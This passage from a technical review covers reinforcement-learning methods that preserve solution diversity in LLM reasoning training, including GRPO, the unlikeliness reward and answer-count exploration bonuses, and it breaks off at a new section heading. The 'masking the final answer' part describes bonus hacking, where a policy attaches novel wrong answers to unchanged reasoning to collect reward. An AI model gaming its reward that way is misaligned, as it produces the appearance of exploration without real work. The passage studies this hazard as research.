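Some of the rank bias that the uplift rate measures could be a bias against long proofs. The probability of a whole proof is a product of token probabilities, so long proofs tend to rank low even if every step is ordinary. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for length in a related method for this reason.

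*F-GRPO* (2026) found a similar effect outside Lean. It tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that were rare under the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that GRPO made them even less likely. Their probability fell more with groups of 8 responses than with groups of 2 or 32.

He and colleagues also reproduced rank bias without a language model. In their toy environment, a problem is a list s of ten numbers, and a small neural network answers by choosing one of 128 actions. Each action a has its own hidden list v_a, and it is correct if

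s · v_a ≥ τ

They trained the network with GRPO for 200 steps at τ = 1 and then tested it at τ = 4 and τ = 5, where fewer actions are correct. At the training threshold, pass@k rose for every k. At the higher thresholds, pass@32 fell during training, and at τ = 5 it ended near chance. The unlikeliness reward made the uplift rates much more even and improved pass@32 at τ = 5.

This result depends on the test having a higher threshold than training. An action that scores 1.1 earns the same training reward as one that scores 6, so GRPO can settle on actions that fail the harder test. The toy example therefore shows how a loss of variety hurts performance on problems harder than those in training, but it doesn't show a loss of coverage on the training problems.

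### Where the bias comes from

The GRPO objective does not favour common proofs. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20% adds as much to the objective as raising a common proof's probability by 20%, and it takes less probability from other responses. He et al. therefore guess that the bias toward common proofs comes from the optimiser, but they do not test this.

Repetition is a simpler explanation. Park and colleagues point out that a likely response appears several times in a group and collects credit each time. Suppose a policy writes a common correct proof with probability 0.80, a rare correct proof with probability 0.01 and a failed proof with probability 0.19, and each has its own adjustable score. A group of eight contains the common proof six times and the other two once each. GRPO gives every correct response an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65:

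| Proof | Probability | Copies | Total push on its score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.80 | 6 | +2.27 | +0.95 |
| Rare, correct | 0.01 | 1 | +0.38 | −0.94 |
| Failed | 0.19 | 1 | −2.65 | −3.96 |

The last column is per unit of step size. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a proof becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average, which is 1.32 here. The rare proof's probability therefore fell, even though the proof appeared in the group and earned a positive advantage. The effect is less direct in a language model because real proofs share tokens and parameters, but it can occur even when the optimiser works correctly.

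Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that two other effects reduce diversity, a selection bias and a reinforcement bias. Under the selection bias, correct responses that the base model writes more often are more likely to be sampled and reinforced. Under the reinforcement bias, each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had. Neither explains the uplift rates. He and colleagues measured only proofs that appeared in a group, so selection had already happened. The reinforcement bias multiplies the probability of every correct proof by the same factor, which leaves their relative shares unchanged.

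Sampling noise can worsen the loss of diversity over many steps. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, including two separate families of correct responses that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one family became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 steps. The unlikeliness reward cannot bring back a family that has stopped appearing, because it acts only on sampled responses.

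### The reward formula

The reward of response i is

r_i = R_i × [1 − β × (G − rank_i) / G]

R_i is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, G is the group size, and β is the strength of the unlikeliness reward, which He and colleagues set to 0.25. The rank is the response's position when the group is sorted from most to least probable under the current policy. He and colleagues define ranks as running from 1 to G but also give the most probable response rank 0, which is inconsistent.

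Counting from 0 in a group of eight, the likeliest response earns 1 − 0.25 × 8/8 = 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely earns 1 − 0.25 × 1/8 ≈ 0.97. Counting from 1 would give 0.78 and 1. A wrong proof earns 0 at any rank. The next table shows a group with three correct proofs, at ranks 0, 3 and 7:

| Response | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with the unlikeliness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
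| Correct, rank 0 | 0.75 | +1.29 | +1.03 |
| Correct, rank 3 | 0.84 | +1.29 | +1.25 |
| Correct, rank 7 | 0.97 | +1.29 | +1.55 |
| Each of the five wrong proofs | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The total credit for correct proofs hardly changes, but the rarest proof now gets 50% more than the most likely one. In the earlier example with six copies of the common proof, if those copies are ranked 0 to 5, the reward reduces the fall in the rare proof's log-probability from 0.94 to 0.16, so the rare proof still becomes less likely.

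If a group contains exactly one correct proof, GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of the unlikeliness reward, as it does for PKPO. For a theorem that the policy proves once in 512 attempts on average, 6% of groups of 32 contain a correct proof, but only 0.2% contain two or more. The reward therefore almost never affects training on the theorems that matter most for pass@512, which weakens the argument about 1/k. Any gain on those theorems has to be indirect, for instance because rare methods that the policy retains on easier theorems also work on harder ones.

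He and colleagues continue to skip groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong. Without this rule, in a group of eight correct proofs, the most likely would get an advantage of −1.53 and the least likely +1.53, however small β was. Correctness does not always decide the direction of an update, although He and colleagues say it does. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the failure is the least likely response, the mean reward is 0.84. The most likely correct proof receives a reward of 0.75, so its advantage is negative and the update makes it less likely.

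### More optimisation steps per batch

Standard implementations of GRPO take one optimisation step per batch of samples. He and colleagues found that taking two or three steps on the same batch also helps rare proofs. The first step may push the likeliest correct proofs past the clipping limit. Those proofs then stop contributing, and later steps act on the rarer proofs still below it. With only one step, clipping has no effect, because the old and new policies are still identical when the algorithm computes the gradient.

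The uplift rates fit this account. With extra steps, GRPO raised the probability of correct proofs more often at every likelihood level, including the rare ones, but it still favoured likelier proofs. With the unlikeliness reward and two steps, training raised the probability of rare correct proofs more often than that of common ones.

Extra optimisation steps on each batch slow training. Sampling and checking 32 attempts at each of 16 problems took about 120 seconds, and each optimisation step added about 70, so a batch took about 190 seconds with one step and 330 with three. With four steps, training became unstable. He and colleagues prefer the unlikeliness reward because it adds almost no computation.

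### Results on Lean theorems

The starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a Lean prover fine-tuned on example proofs. Most of the training theorems came from Lean Workbook, which contains about 140,000 statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematics. He et al. chose about 10,000 that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had solved and added 244 from the validation set of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-level problems. They held out 200 theorems for testing, leaving about 9,600 for training.

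Each run went through the training theorems once and drew 32 attempts at each. Since no theorem came up twice, the number solved measures success within 32 attempts on new theorems as training progressed:

| Run | Steps per batch | KL coefficient | β | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | – | 7,860 |
| GRPO, extra steps | 2 | 0.10 | – | 8,008 |
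| GRPO, extra steps | 3 | 0.10 | – | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, extra steps | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 8,065 |

The best run solved 358 more theorems than the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO solved 153 more. Much of the difference came from changes other than the reward. The two runs with two steps per batch differ only in whether they use the unlikeliness reward, and their results differ by 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the total. This effect is small enough that repeating the runs with another random seed could change it noticeably.

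On the held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved pass@k at large k, measured up to 512 attempts, but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2 compared with ordinary GRPO. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the reward weakens the push towards the most likely correct proof and can reverse it on theorems the policy nearly always proves.

He and colleagues also counted the different proofs generated at each step. The count fell steadily in most runs, but with the unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch, it fell at first and later recovered. They suggest that the reward penalises proofs once they dominate, which lets rarer correct ones return. However, the count measures variety of text, so a policy could raise it by writing the same argument in wordier or less usual ways. Cao, Wen and Chen avoid this in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) by judging rarity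 by strategy instead of probability, as a later section describes.

For a larger run, they trained with the unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch on 11,000 harder theorems. They compared the result with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained from the same starting model with GRPO. Each cell gives pass@32 and then pass@128, in percent:

| Model | miniF2F test | Held-out theorems |
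|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1 / 49.2 | 78.3 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 49.2 / 51.2 | 84.8 / 87.5 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 48.8 / 50.6 | 84.3 / 88.8 |

The unlikeliness model clearly had higher coverage than the starting model at 128 attempts on the held-out theorems. Its differences from DeepSeek's model are about the size of the reported errors. Since DeepSeek used ordinary GRPO on data it did not release, that comparison provides little evidence about the reward itself. A plain GRPO run on the same 11,000 theorems would be more informative.

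These miniF2F scores are now far below the best. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a July survey, lists 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 8,192 attempts, and 243 of the 244 test problems for Seed-Prover. Even the small prover in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), built with modest computing resources, reached 50.8% with 16 attempts. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several provers have now reportedly solved all 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench. These systems differ greatly in size and search method, so their scores are not evidence for or against the unlikeliness reward. But the strongest provers have almost no room left to show gains in coverage on miniF2F.

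### The KL penalty as a confound

Every improved run in the first experiment also used a KL coefficient of 0.10, five times that of the GRPO baseline. The stronger penalty alone might have preserved coverage, so He and colleagues ran a control that changed only the KL coefficient. Pass@k at large k no longer fell, but it did not rise much above the starting model's, and training still did not make rare proofs more likely.

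This control suggests that the KL penalty prevents the loss, but that most of the gain over the starting model requires the unlikeliness reward or extra steps. Yue and colleagues found instead that a KL penalty greatly lowered pass@128, but they used a coefficient of 0.001, a hundred times smaller, and trained on ordinary mathematics.

In theory, a KL penalty should protect rare correct solutions completely. If training reached the exact maximum of the reward minus β_KL times the KL divergence, the policy would be

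π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(R(y) / β_KL)

The probability of every correct response would then rise by the same factor relative to the incorrect ones, so the proportions among correct responses would stay as they were in the base model. With β_KL = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would raise a 1% base success rate to above 99%, but training doesn't get near this optimum.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the gap to the kind of divergence that reinforcement learning minimises. This divergence strongly penalises probability on wrong responses but hardly penalises leaving out some correct ones. Their method, α-DPG, has a parameter, α, that sets the balance between accuracy and coverage. In their Lean experiments, low values of α gave a higher pass@256 than any other method they compared, and high values gave the highest pass@1,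 so there was still a trade-off between the two.

### Tests outside Lean

The reward has done much worse in ordinary mathematics. Li, Galhotra and Cardie trained two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH and averaged their scores over six benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Unlikeliness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 20.9 / 44.2 | 24.8 / 45.4 | 16.4 / 40.9 |
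| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 36.7 / 59.9 | 37.9 / 60.2 | 23.8 / 56.5 |

Training with the unlikeliness reward lowered both models' pass@1 and pass@8, with most of the loss in pass@1. On the school word problems of GSM8K, the larger model's pass@1 fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, while its pass@8 fell only from 92.3% to 92.0%. It could still solve nearly all the problems it had solved before, but much less reliably. Eight attempts are too few to show whether coverage improved at large k, where the reward is supposed to help.

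Gai and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the reward's strength. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four given numbers to reach a target, with five responses per prompt. Of six strengths from 0.05 to 0.30, the weakest gave the best pass@64. At 0.15 and above, training collapsed and accuracy fell to zero, although He and colleagues had used 0.25 in Lean without a collapse. The small group size may have contributed. Gai and colleagues also do not mention skipping groups in which every response is correct. If they omitted that rule, those groups would have produced large updates based only on rarity.

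Their own method, differential smoothing, treats correct and incorrect responses differently:

advantage of a correct response = A_i − γ_p log π(y_i)

advantage of an incorrect response = A_i + γ_n log π(y_i)

A_i is the GRPO advantage. Log-probabilities are negative, so a rare correct response gains more than a common one. With γ_p = 0.01, a log-probability of −20 adds 0.2 and one of −80 adds 0.8. Among incorrect responses, the rare ones lose the most, which discourages the policy from spreading probability over many kinds of error. The unlikeliness reward has no such term for incorrect responses, which all earn zero.

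Differential smoothing beat the unlikeliness reward at every k on both Countdown and MATH500. Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, it improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. In a test that went up to 8,192 attempts, GRPO's pass@k ended 3.8 points below the base model's, while differential smoothing's ended 1.6 points above it. This is good evidence that rewarding rare correct solutions need not reduce single-sample accuracy, although the comparison with the unlikeliness reward comes from the paper that proposed differential smoothing.

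Park and colleagues also got better results in ordinary mathematics with a probability-based weight. Their method, ReCo, divides each response's contribution by its average token probability (a geometric mean), so that long responses don't count as rare merely because of their length. It also reduces updates on tokens that the policy already chooses almost every time. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@64 over five benchmarks was 68.4% for the base model, 69.0% after GRPO and 72.6% after ReCo. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 59.7% to 46.2% after GRPO, but only to 57.5% after ReCo. ReCo's pass@1 was about the same as GRPO's. These results do not isolate the effect of rewarding rarity, because ReCo also changes the token updates.

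The number of ways to solve a problem may partly explain why results differ between tasks. Gai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to count the solution approaches for 200 problems from each of four tasks. The average was 15.7 for Countdown and 3.7 for mathematics. An entropy bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4 points on Countdown and lowered it by 6.0 points in mathematics. Many Lean theorems also have several valid proofs, so a reward for rare solutions has more alternatives to reinforce there than on a word problem with one obvious method.

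It is still unclear whether the unlikeliness reward helps models that write long chains of thought. He and colleagues limited proofs to 512 tokens and left longer reasoning to future work, and the mathematics tests by Gai and colleagues and by Li, Galhotra and Cardie used ordinary instruction-tuned models. Longer responses would probably make the ranking less meaningful, because over thousands of tokens, differences in length and wording could easily affect the total probability more than the choice of method does.

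## Outcome-based exploration: bonuses for rarely seen final answers

Song and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed outcome-based exploration in September 2025. The method counts how often each final answer has appeared and adds an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for rarely seen answers. The unlikeliness reward, by contrast, ranks whole responses by probability. Wrong answers earn the exploration bonus as well as correct ones, so a group in which every response fails can still produce an update. Such a group produces no update under pass@k training or the unlikeliness reward.

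### Training as sampling

Song and colleagues compared the responses sampled during training with the same number sampled from the unchanged base model. A training run that samples n responses per question in each pass produces nT responses to each question over T passes, from a policy that keeps changing. For both training and the base model, they kept running counts of the questions solved and the different answers produced. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and on 3,840 harder problems from the data behind DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

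GRPO solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of them with the same number of samples. If training on one question did not affect the others, the base model could not overtake GRPO on average, because the policy would not change on a question until it had solved that question.

On questions still unsolved, GRPO had produced fewer different answers than the base model, which points to the cause. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. As the policy concentrates its answers on the questions it solves, its answers to the other questions also become less varied, because the parameters are shared. The comparison is a little loose, since GRPO and the base model don't have identical sets of unsolved questions. But early in training, GRPO's unsolved questions should be the harder ones, and harder questions usually draw more different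 answers, so the mismatch would tend to hide the effect.

Bonuses for rare answers are practical because each question has fewer than 50 different answers on average, so a program can keep a count for each one. This would be infeasible for whole chains of thought.

### Four bonuses on one batch

All four versions add a term to the GRPO advantage A_i:

weight of response i = A_i + c × b_i

The coefficient c was 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. The plain count bonus comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) method for bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and favours those tried least. If training has already sampled the answer N times for that question, then

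b_i = min(1, 1/√N)

A new answer earns 1, and an answer seen 100 times earns 0.1.

The mean-baseline version (UCB-Mean) subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the batch. A wrong answer that has been seen many times can still get a positive bonus. If seven responses give an answer seen 400 times and the eighth gives one seen 100 times, the eighth gets 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05.

The constant-baseline version (UCB-Con) avoids this by subtracting a fixed number b_0. With b_0 = 0.5, the term is positive for an answer's first three visits, zero at the fourth and negative after that. An answer that appears in four of a batch's eight samples therefore reaches zero in a single pass. Song and colleagues used 0.5 on the DAPO questions and 1 on MATH. With b_0 = 1 the term is never positive, so on MATH this version only penalised repeated answers.

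The batch penalty ignores history and looks only at the n responses in the current batch:

b_i = −(number of other responses with the same answer) / n

Here is one batch of eight responses to a question whose correct answer is 12:

| Answer | Copies | Earlier visits | Count bonus | Mean baseline | Constant baseline, 0.5 | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, wrong | 4 | 100 | 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.375 |
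| 18, wrong | 2 | 16 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 12, correct | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | +0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, wrong | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.80 | +0.50 | 0 |

GRPO gives the correct response +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With the constant baseline and c = 0.2, the bonus changes the weight of the new answer 7 to −0.28 and that of each 15 to −0.46. At these settings, a wrong answer always keeps a negative weight when the batch contains a success. If the correct response were missing, every GRPO advantage would be zero and the update would come entirely from the bonus, which would be +0.10 for the answer 7 and −0.08 for each 15.

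When all eight responses in a batch are correct, GRPO's advantages are also zero, and the constant baseline would make a well-known correct answer less likely. Song and colleagues therefore switch the term off for such batches in both baseline versions. They do not mention doing this for the batch penalty, but it would make little difference. On questions the policy nearly always solves, GRPO's expected push towards the correct answer is about 15 times as strong as the penalty's push away from it, even at c = 0.2.

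They also tried the reverse of the batch penalty, a bonus of 1 for each answer that appears only once in the batch. It brought no meaningful improvement in training or testing.

### Masking the final answer

A policy can earn a bonus for new answers without changing its reasoning, which Song and colleagues call bonus hacking. Suppose the reasoning in a response leads to 12, but its final answer is 47. Because 47 is new, it earns the full bonus, so an ordinary update would teach the policy to attach new answers to the same reasoning.

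To prevent this, Song and colleagues mask the final answer during the update. The probability of a response is π(y | x) × π(a | y, x), where x is the question, y the reasoning and a the answer. With the mask, the gradient passes only through π(y | x), so the policy can gain from the bonus only by changing its reasoning. This rules out the easiest way to exploit the bonus, but the policy could still learn to insert an error a few lines earlier, in the unmasked reasoning. They report no unmasked run, so it is unclear how much the mask matters in practice.

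### Better training scores without better test scores

With the plain count bonus, the policy solved more training questions than with GRPO and tried more answers on the unsolved ones, especially on the harder question set. On the tests, the bonus clearly helped only Llama trained on MATH. Qwen's final pass@1 was slightly lower than with GRPO.

Song and colleagues' explanation is that the bonus was designed for bandit problems, where rewards are random. A gambler has to try a machine many times to learn its value, and a bonus that shrinks as 1/√N matches the remaining uncertainty. A verifier gives the same verdict every time, so there is nothing more to learn about the answer 15 once it has been rejected. Yet the bonus is still 0.71 after two visits and 0.58 after three. They suspect that these redundant visits to wrong answers hurt generalisation, which is why they introduced the baselines.

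The account is plausible for the bonus as a whole but doesn't really explain why a constant baseline should help. As the paper acknowledges, subtracting the same constant for every response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so on average the policy has the same incentive to revisit wrong answers with or without the baseline. The exception for all-correct batches does change the expected gradient by adding a push towards correct answers, but with c = 0.2 and b_0 = 0.5 this is at most about 2% of GRPO's own push on a question solved 90% of the time. The improvement more likely comes from less noisy updates, and some of it may be chance.

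### Exploring over a run and exploring within a batch

Classical exploration aims to find the best action during training, which the final policy can then take every time. But repeated sampling, such as drawing 32 responses from the finished model, requires responses that differ from one another.

Suppose a question stays unsolved for 100 passes, with eight responses per pass. The count bonuses favour a policy that gives the same answer in all eight responses but switches to a new answer at every pass. This policy tries 100 answers over the run, although each batch contains only one. The batch penalty allows a policy to give the same eight different answers at every pass. Its batches are as varied as possible, so they incur no penalty, but the policy tries only eight answers in 100 passes.

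Real policies fall between these extremes, and Song and colleagues found that pursuing one aim usually helped with the other. During training, the model solved more questions and tried more answers with the constant baseline. The batch penalty gave the final model better pass@k at large k.

### Results on mathematics

Each run lasted 700 steps with 256 questions per step and eight responses per question, which is about 24 passes through MATH or 47 through the DAPO questions. Song and colleagues repeated every run with three seeds. They tested on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and AMC 2023, drawing 32 responses to each question. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@32 at the end of training, in percent:

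| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO questions | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Mean baseline | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Constant baseline | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

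The batch penalty beat GRPO in all four settings, by 0.1 to 3.1 points at pass@1 and 1.4 to 4.8 at pass@32. It showed no sign of the loss in single-sample accuracy that Walder and Karkhanis found with pass@k training. The constant baseline also raised pass@1 in all four settings, but its pass@32 was below GRPO's for Qwen on MATH. For Llama, the standard deviation between seeds reached 3.4 points at pass@32, so the agreement across settings is better evidence than any single gain.

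Song and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run. Comparing pass@32 there with pass@32 at the end gives a less favourable picture:

| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO questions | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.5 → 39.5 | 47.4 → 36.2 | 63.4 → 59.3 | 62.7 → 58.0 |
| Constant baseline | 47.3 → 41.7 | 44.8 → 39.3 | 63.6 → 57.8 | 64.2 → 58.9 |
| Batch penalty | 46.7 → 42.6 | 46.9 → 41.0 | 62.9 → 61.0 | 63.1 → 59.4 |

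At their best checkpoints, GRPO and the batch penalty were within half a point of each other. The penalty reduced the later decline in every setting but did not stop it. Stopping GRPO at the right moment would have given a higher pass@32 than any of the bonuses did at step 700. The bonuses might still be preferable, because they slightly raised the best pass@1 (from 40.3% to 41.9% for Qwen on the DAPO questions, with the constant baseline) and because nobody knows in advance when to stop.

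The tables omit the base models and report results only up to k = 32. As with PKPO, the results do not show whether the method restores coverage to the base model's level.

To measure variety directly, Song and colleagues counted the different answers in a batch of eight, averaged over two seeds:

| Method | Solved questions | Unsolved questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 2.88 |
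| Constant baseline | 2.27 | 4.86 | 2.93 |
| Batch penalty | 2.28 | 5.39 | 3.23 |

The batch penalty added about half a distinct answer per batch on unsolved questions and almost none on solved ones. Different answers are useful only while the correct one is missing, so the extra variety came where it could help. If the last column averages over all questions, the figures imply that about 30% of questions were unsolved under the batch penalty and 25% under the constant baseline, which fits the batch penalty's weaker training results. Wrong responses were also more random with the penalty, with a mean token entropy of 0.153 compared with 0.096 for GRPO, but the standard deviation of 0.07 makes that difference unreliable.

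A further experiment trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts. Both the constant baseline and the batch penalty solved more of these than GRPO, and the gap was larger than on the other sets, as one would expect of methods that still update when every response is wrong. However, training on this set did not meaningfully improve any method's test scores.

### Outcome-based bandits

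Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem in which a learner chooses among K arms, which stand for reasoning traces. Each arm leads to one of m outcomes, which stand for final answers. There are far fewer outcomes than arms, and the expected reward depends only on the outcome. Regret is the expected reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best outcome.

The paper's first theorem shows that, in general, regret can grow with the number of arms K even when there are few outcomes. For any algorithm, some instance of the problem forces regret of at least order min(T, K). In the proof, only a small number s of arms lead to the best outcome. The learner gets no information about which arms these are until it draws one by chance, which takes on the order of K/s draws. If ten of a million traces lead to the best answer, finding one takes on the order of 100,000 draws,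 however few distinct answers there are.

The second theorem gives an algorithm with regret of at most order √(mT log T), which does not depend on K. It needs a strong assumption about generalisation. Once the learner has seen one arm lead to an outcome, it must know every other arm that leads there, so that it can choose or avoid that outcome at will. For a language model, this would mean that after producing a single response ending in 15, the policy could recognise every chain of thought that ends in 15.

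Song and colleagues call this idealised and prove a softer version, in which the learner can rule out only part of each wrong outcome's arms. If p is the share of arms that lead to the best outcome and ρ the share of all arms that the learner can rule out in this way, regret is at most of order

(1 − ρ)/p + √(mT log T)

With p = 0.001, ruling out half of all arms reduces the first term from 1,000 to 500, but the term still grows as 1/p. On hard questions, the rarity of correct reasoning matters more than the small number of answers. The theorems therefore support counting answers only to the extent that an update on one wrong chain of thought also discourages the others with the same answer. The paper does not measure how much this happens.

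### Whether wrong answers deserve a bonus

A new wrong answer can be a step towards the correct one or just a new mistake. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that different wrong answers at least reflect different reasoning. One AIME 2026 problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Of 32 responses from Qwen3-8B, nine kept only the smaller radius and answered 9, four kept only the larger and answered 41, and six answered 0 because they allowed a negative radius that cancelled the positive one. Across several competitions, a language model judged whether pairs of wrong responses shared a basic error. On 94% of problems, pairs with the same answer were more likely to share an error than pairs with different answers.

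Their method, EDAS, uses the same signal more cautiously. It changes only the weights of wrong responses, and it never makes one positive:

weight of a wrong response = A_i + α × S × (I_i − H) / ln N_w

N_w is the number of wrong responses, and S is the average size of their advantages. I_i is the negative logarithm of the share of wrong responses that give the same answer as response i. H is the average of I_i over the wrong responses, and α = 0.4. In the batch from the earlier table, the EDAS weights are −0.41 for each 15, −0.35 for each 18 and −0.30 for the 7, while the GRPO weight is −0.38 for all of them. If all the wrong responses agree, EDAS increases every penalty by 20%.

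Adding EDAS to DAPO raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 54.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 51.8% to 53.7% for Qwen3-4B. The smaller gain is probably more representative, because the 8B model scored lower than the 4B model after ordinary DAPO training, which suggests that the 8B baseline run went badly. For Qwen3-8B, EDAS also had the highest pass@k at every k from 2 to 32. It solved 30 of the 64 problems that the base model failed in all 32 attempts, while DAPO solved 22. When every answer in a group is wrong, S is zero and EDAS makes no update. This is the one case in which the bonus of Song and colleagues is the only training signal.

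*ExTra* (2026) and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) avoid the problem by giving a novelty bonus only to correct responses. The latter does so to avoid rewarding novel but incorrect reasoning, and it also limits the bonus to 20% of the reward for a correct response. The drawback is again that the policy gets no bonus on questions it has never solved.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) takes a different approach and trains two policies, an explorer and a student. Its bonus rewards responses that a small neural network rates as unfamiliar, rather than counting answers. Adding this bonus directly to DAPO's reward, at weights from 0.25 to 2, lowered mathematics accuracy averaged over three seeds. But a student trained from the explorer did not show this loss, even at a weight of 2, where the explorer's own pass@k had fallen. On Qwen3-1.7B, the student did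 best at a weight of about 0.5 and beat plain DAPO at several weights. This fits the distinction between exploring over a run and performing well at the end of it, because a policy that explores widely can produce useful training data even if it is a poor final model.

### Where the bonus enters the update

A bonus's effect depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO's normalisation. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* for penalties that compare pairs of responses, such as the batch penalty. A response with a new answer avoids the penalty and also lowers the penalties of the rest of its group. The true gradient of the group's total reward includes both effects. If the penalty is applied before the mean is subtracted, it keeps only (n − 2) / (2(n − 1)) of its weight in that gradient. That fraction is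 3/7 for eight responses and zero for two, because two different answers earn equal rewards and subtracting the mean leaves nothing.

Song and colleagues add the penalty after GRPO's normalisation, where by the same analysis it keeps exactly half its weight. Because the penalty is symmetric, doubling c restores the full weight, so the only problem for their results is that the penalty was weaker than the formula suggests. If the penalty were inside the reward and the group size were two, no value of c would help.

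Whether the bonus is added before or after the normalisation matters more in test-time reinforcement learning, where the most common answer replaces the verifier. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large a bonus for rare answers must be to stop the policy from collapsing onto one answer. If the bonus is added before the normalisation, its coefficient must exceed 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G responses, which is 0.51 for eight responses and 0.37 for sixteen. If the bonus is added afterwards, the coefficient must be about two to three times as large.

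The threshold is easy to reproduce if the bonus is the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. Near collapse, a typical mixed group has G − 1 copies of the common answer and one different answer. The majority reward is higher by 1 for the common answer, while the bonus is higher for the other answer by the coefficient times log(G − 1).

In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their model of training on a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. Such exploration can keep a correct answer among the samples, but it cannot make that answer the most common if a wrong answer started out more probable. With a verifier, the correctness reward can make the correct answer the most common as soon as one correct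 response appears.

### Different routes and longer outputs

The four bonuses count answers without measuring how the policy reached them, so eight correct solutions by eight different methods earn the same bonuses as eight copies of one solution. A policy can therefore lose all but one of its methods for solving a question without any change in its bonus. Rewards for differences in reasoning are meant to address this.

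The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Song and colleagues limit it to checkable problems with a manageable number of outcomes. Two valid Lean proofs or two working programs are almost never identical, so nearly every one would count as new. For code, EDAS groups failed programs by error type, such as syntax error or wrong output. These groups are much coarser than numerical answers, and the gain over DAPO on four programming benchmarks was correspondingly modest, from 54.2% to 55.6%.

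More general substitutes estimate novelty from the response itself. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes the bonus from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it produces while processing text. In those experiments, ordinary RL raised pass@k above the base model's at small k, but improving or even preserving it at large k required exploration. *Count Counts* replaces the table of counts with a small Coin Flipping Network, which learns to predict random coin flips attached to each visit. After N visits, its best prediction is the average of N flips, which shrinks towards zero as 1/√N, so a smaller prediction indicates a more familiar response.

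An exploration bonus gave little benefit in one test on a task with many turns, where Song and colleagues expected exploration to matter more. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents that search for paragraphs before they answer, and gave them a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. On one category of problems, with up to 64 attempts each, the trained agent solved four problems that the base model had not, but failed three that the base model had solved. Training on correctness alone produced a larger net gain. The base model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of search queries per problem, so the bonus could add little variety.

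## Semantic diversity rewards: DARLING and DQO

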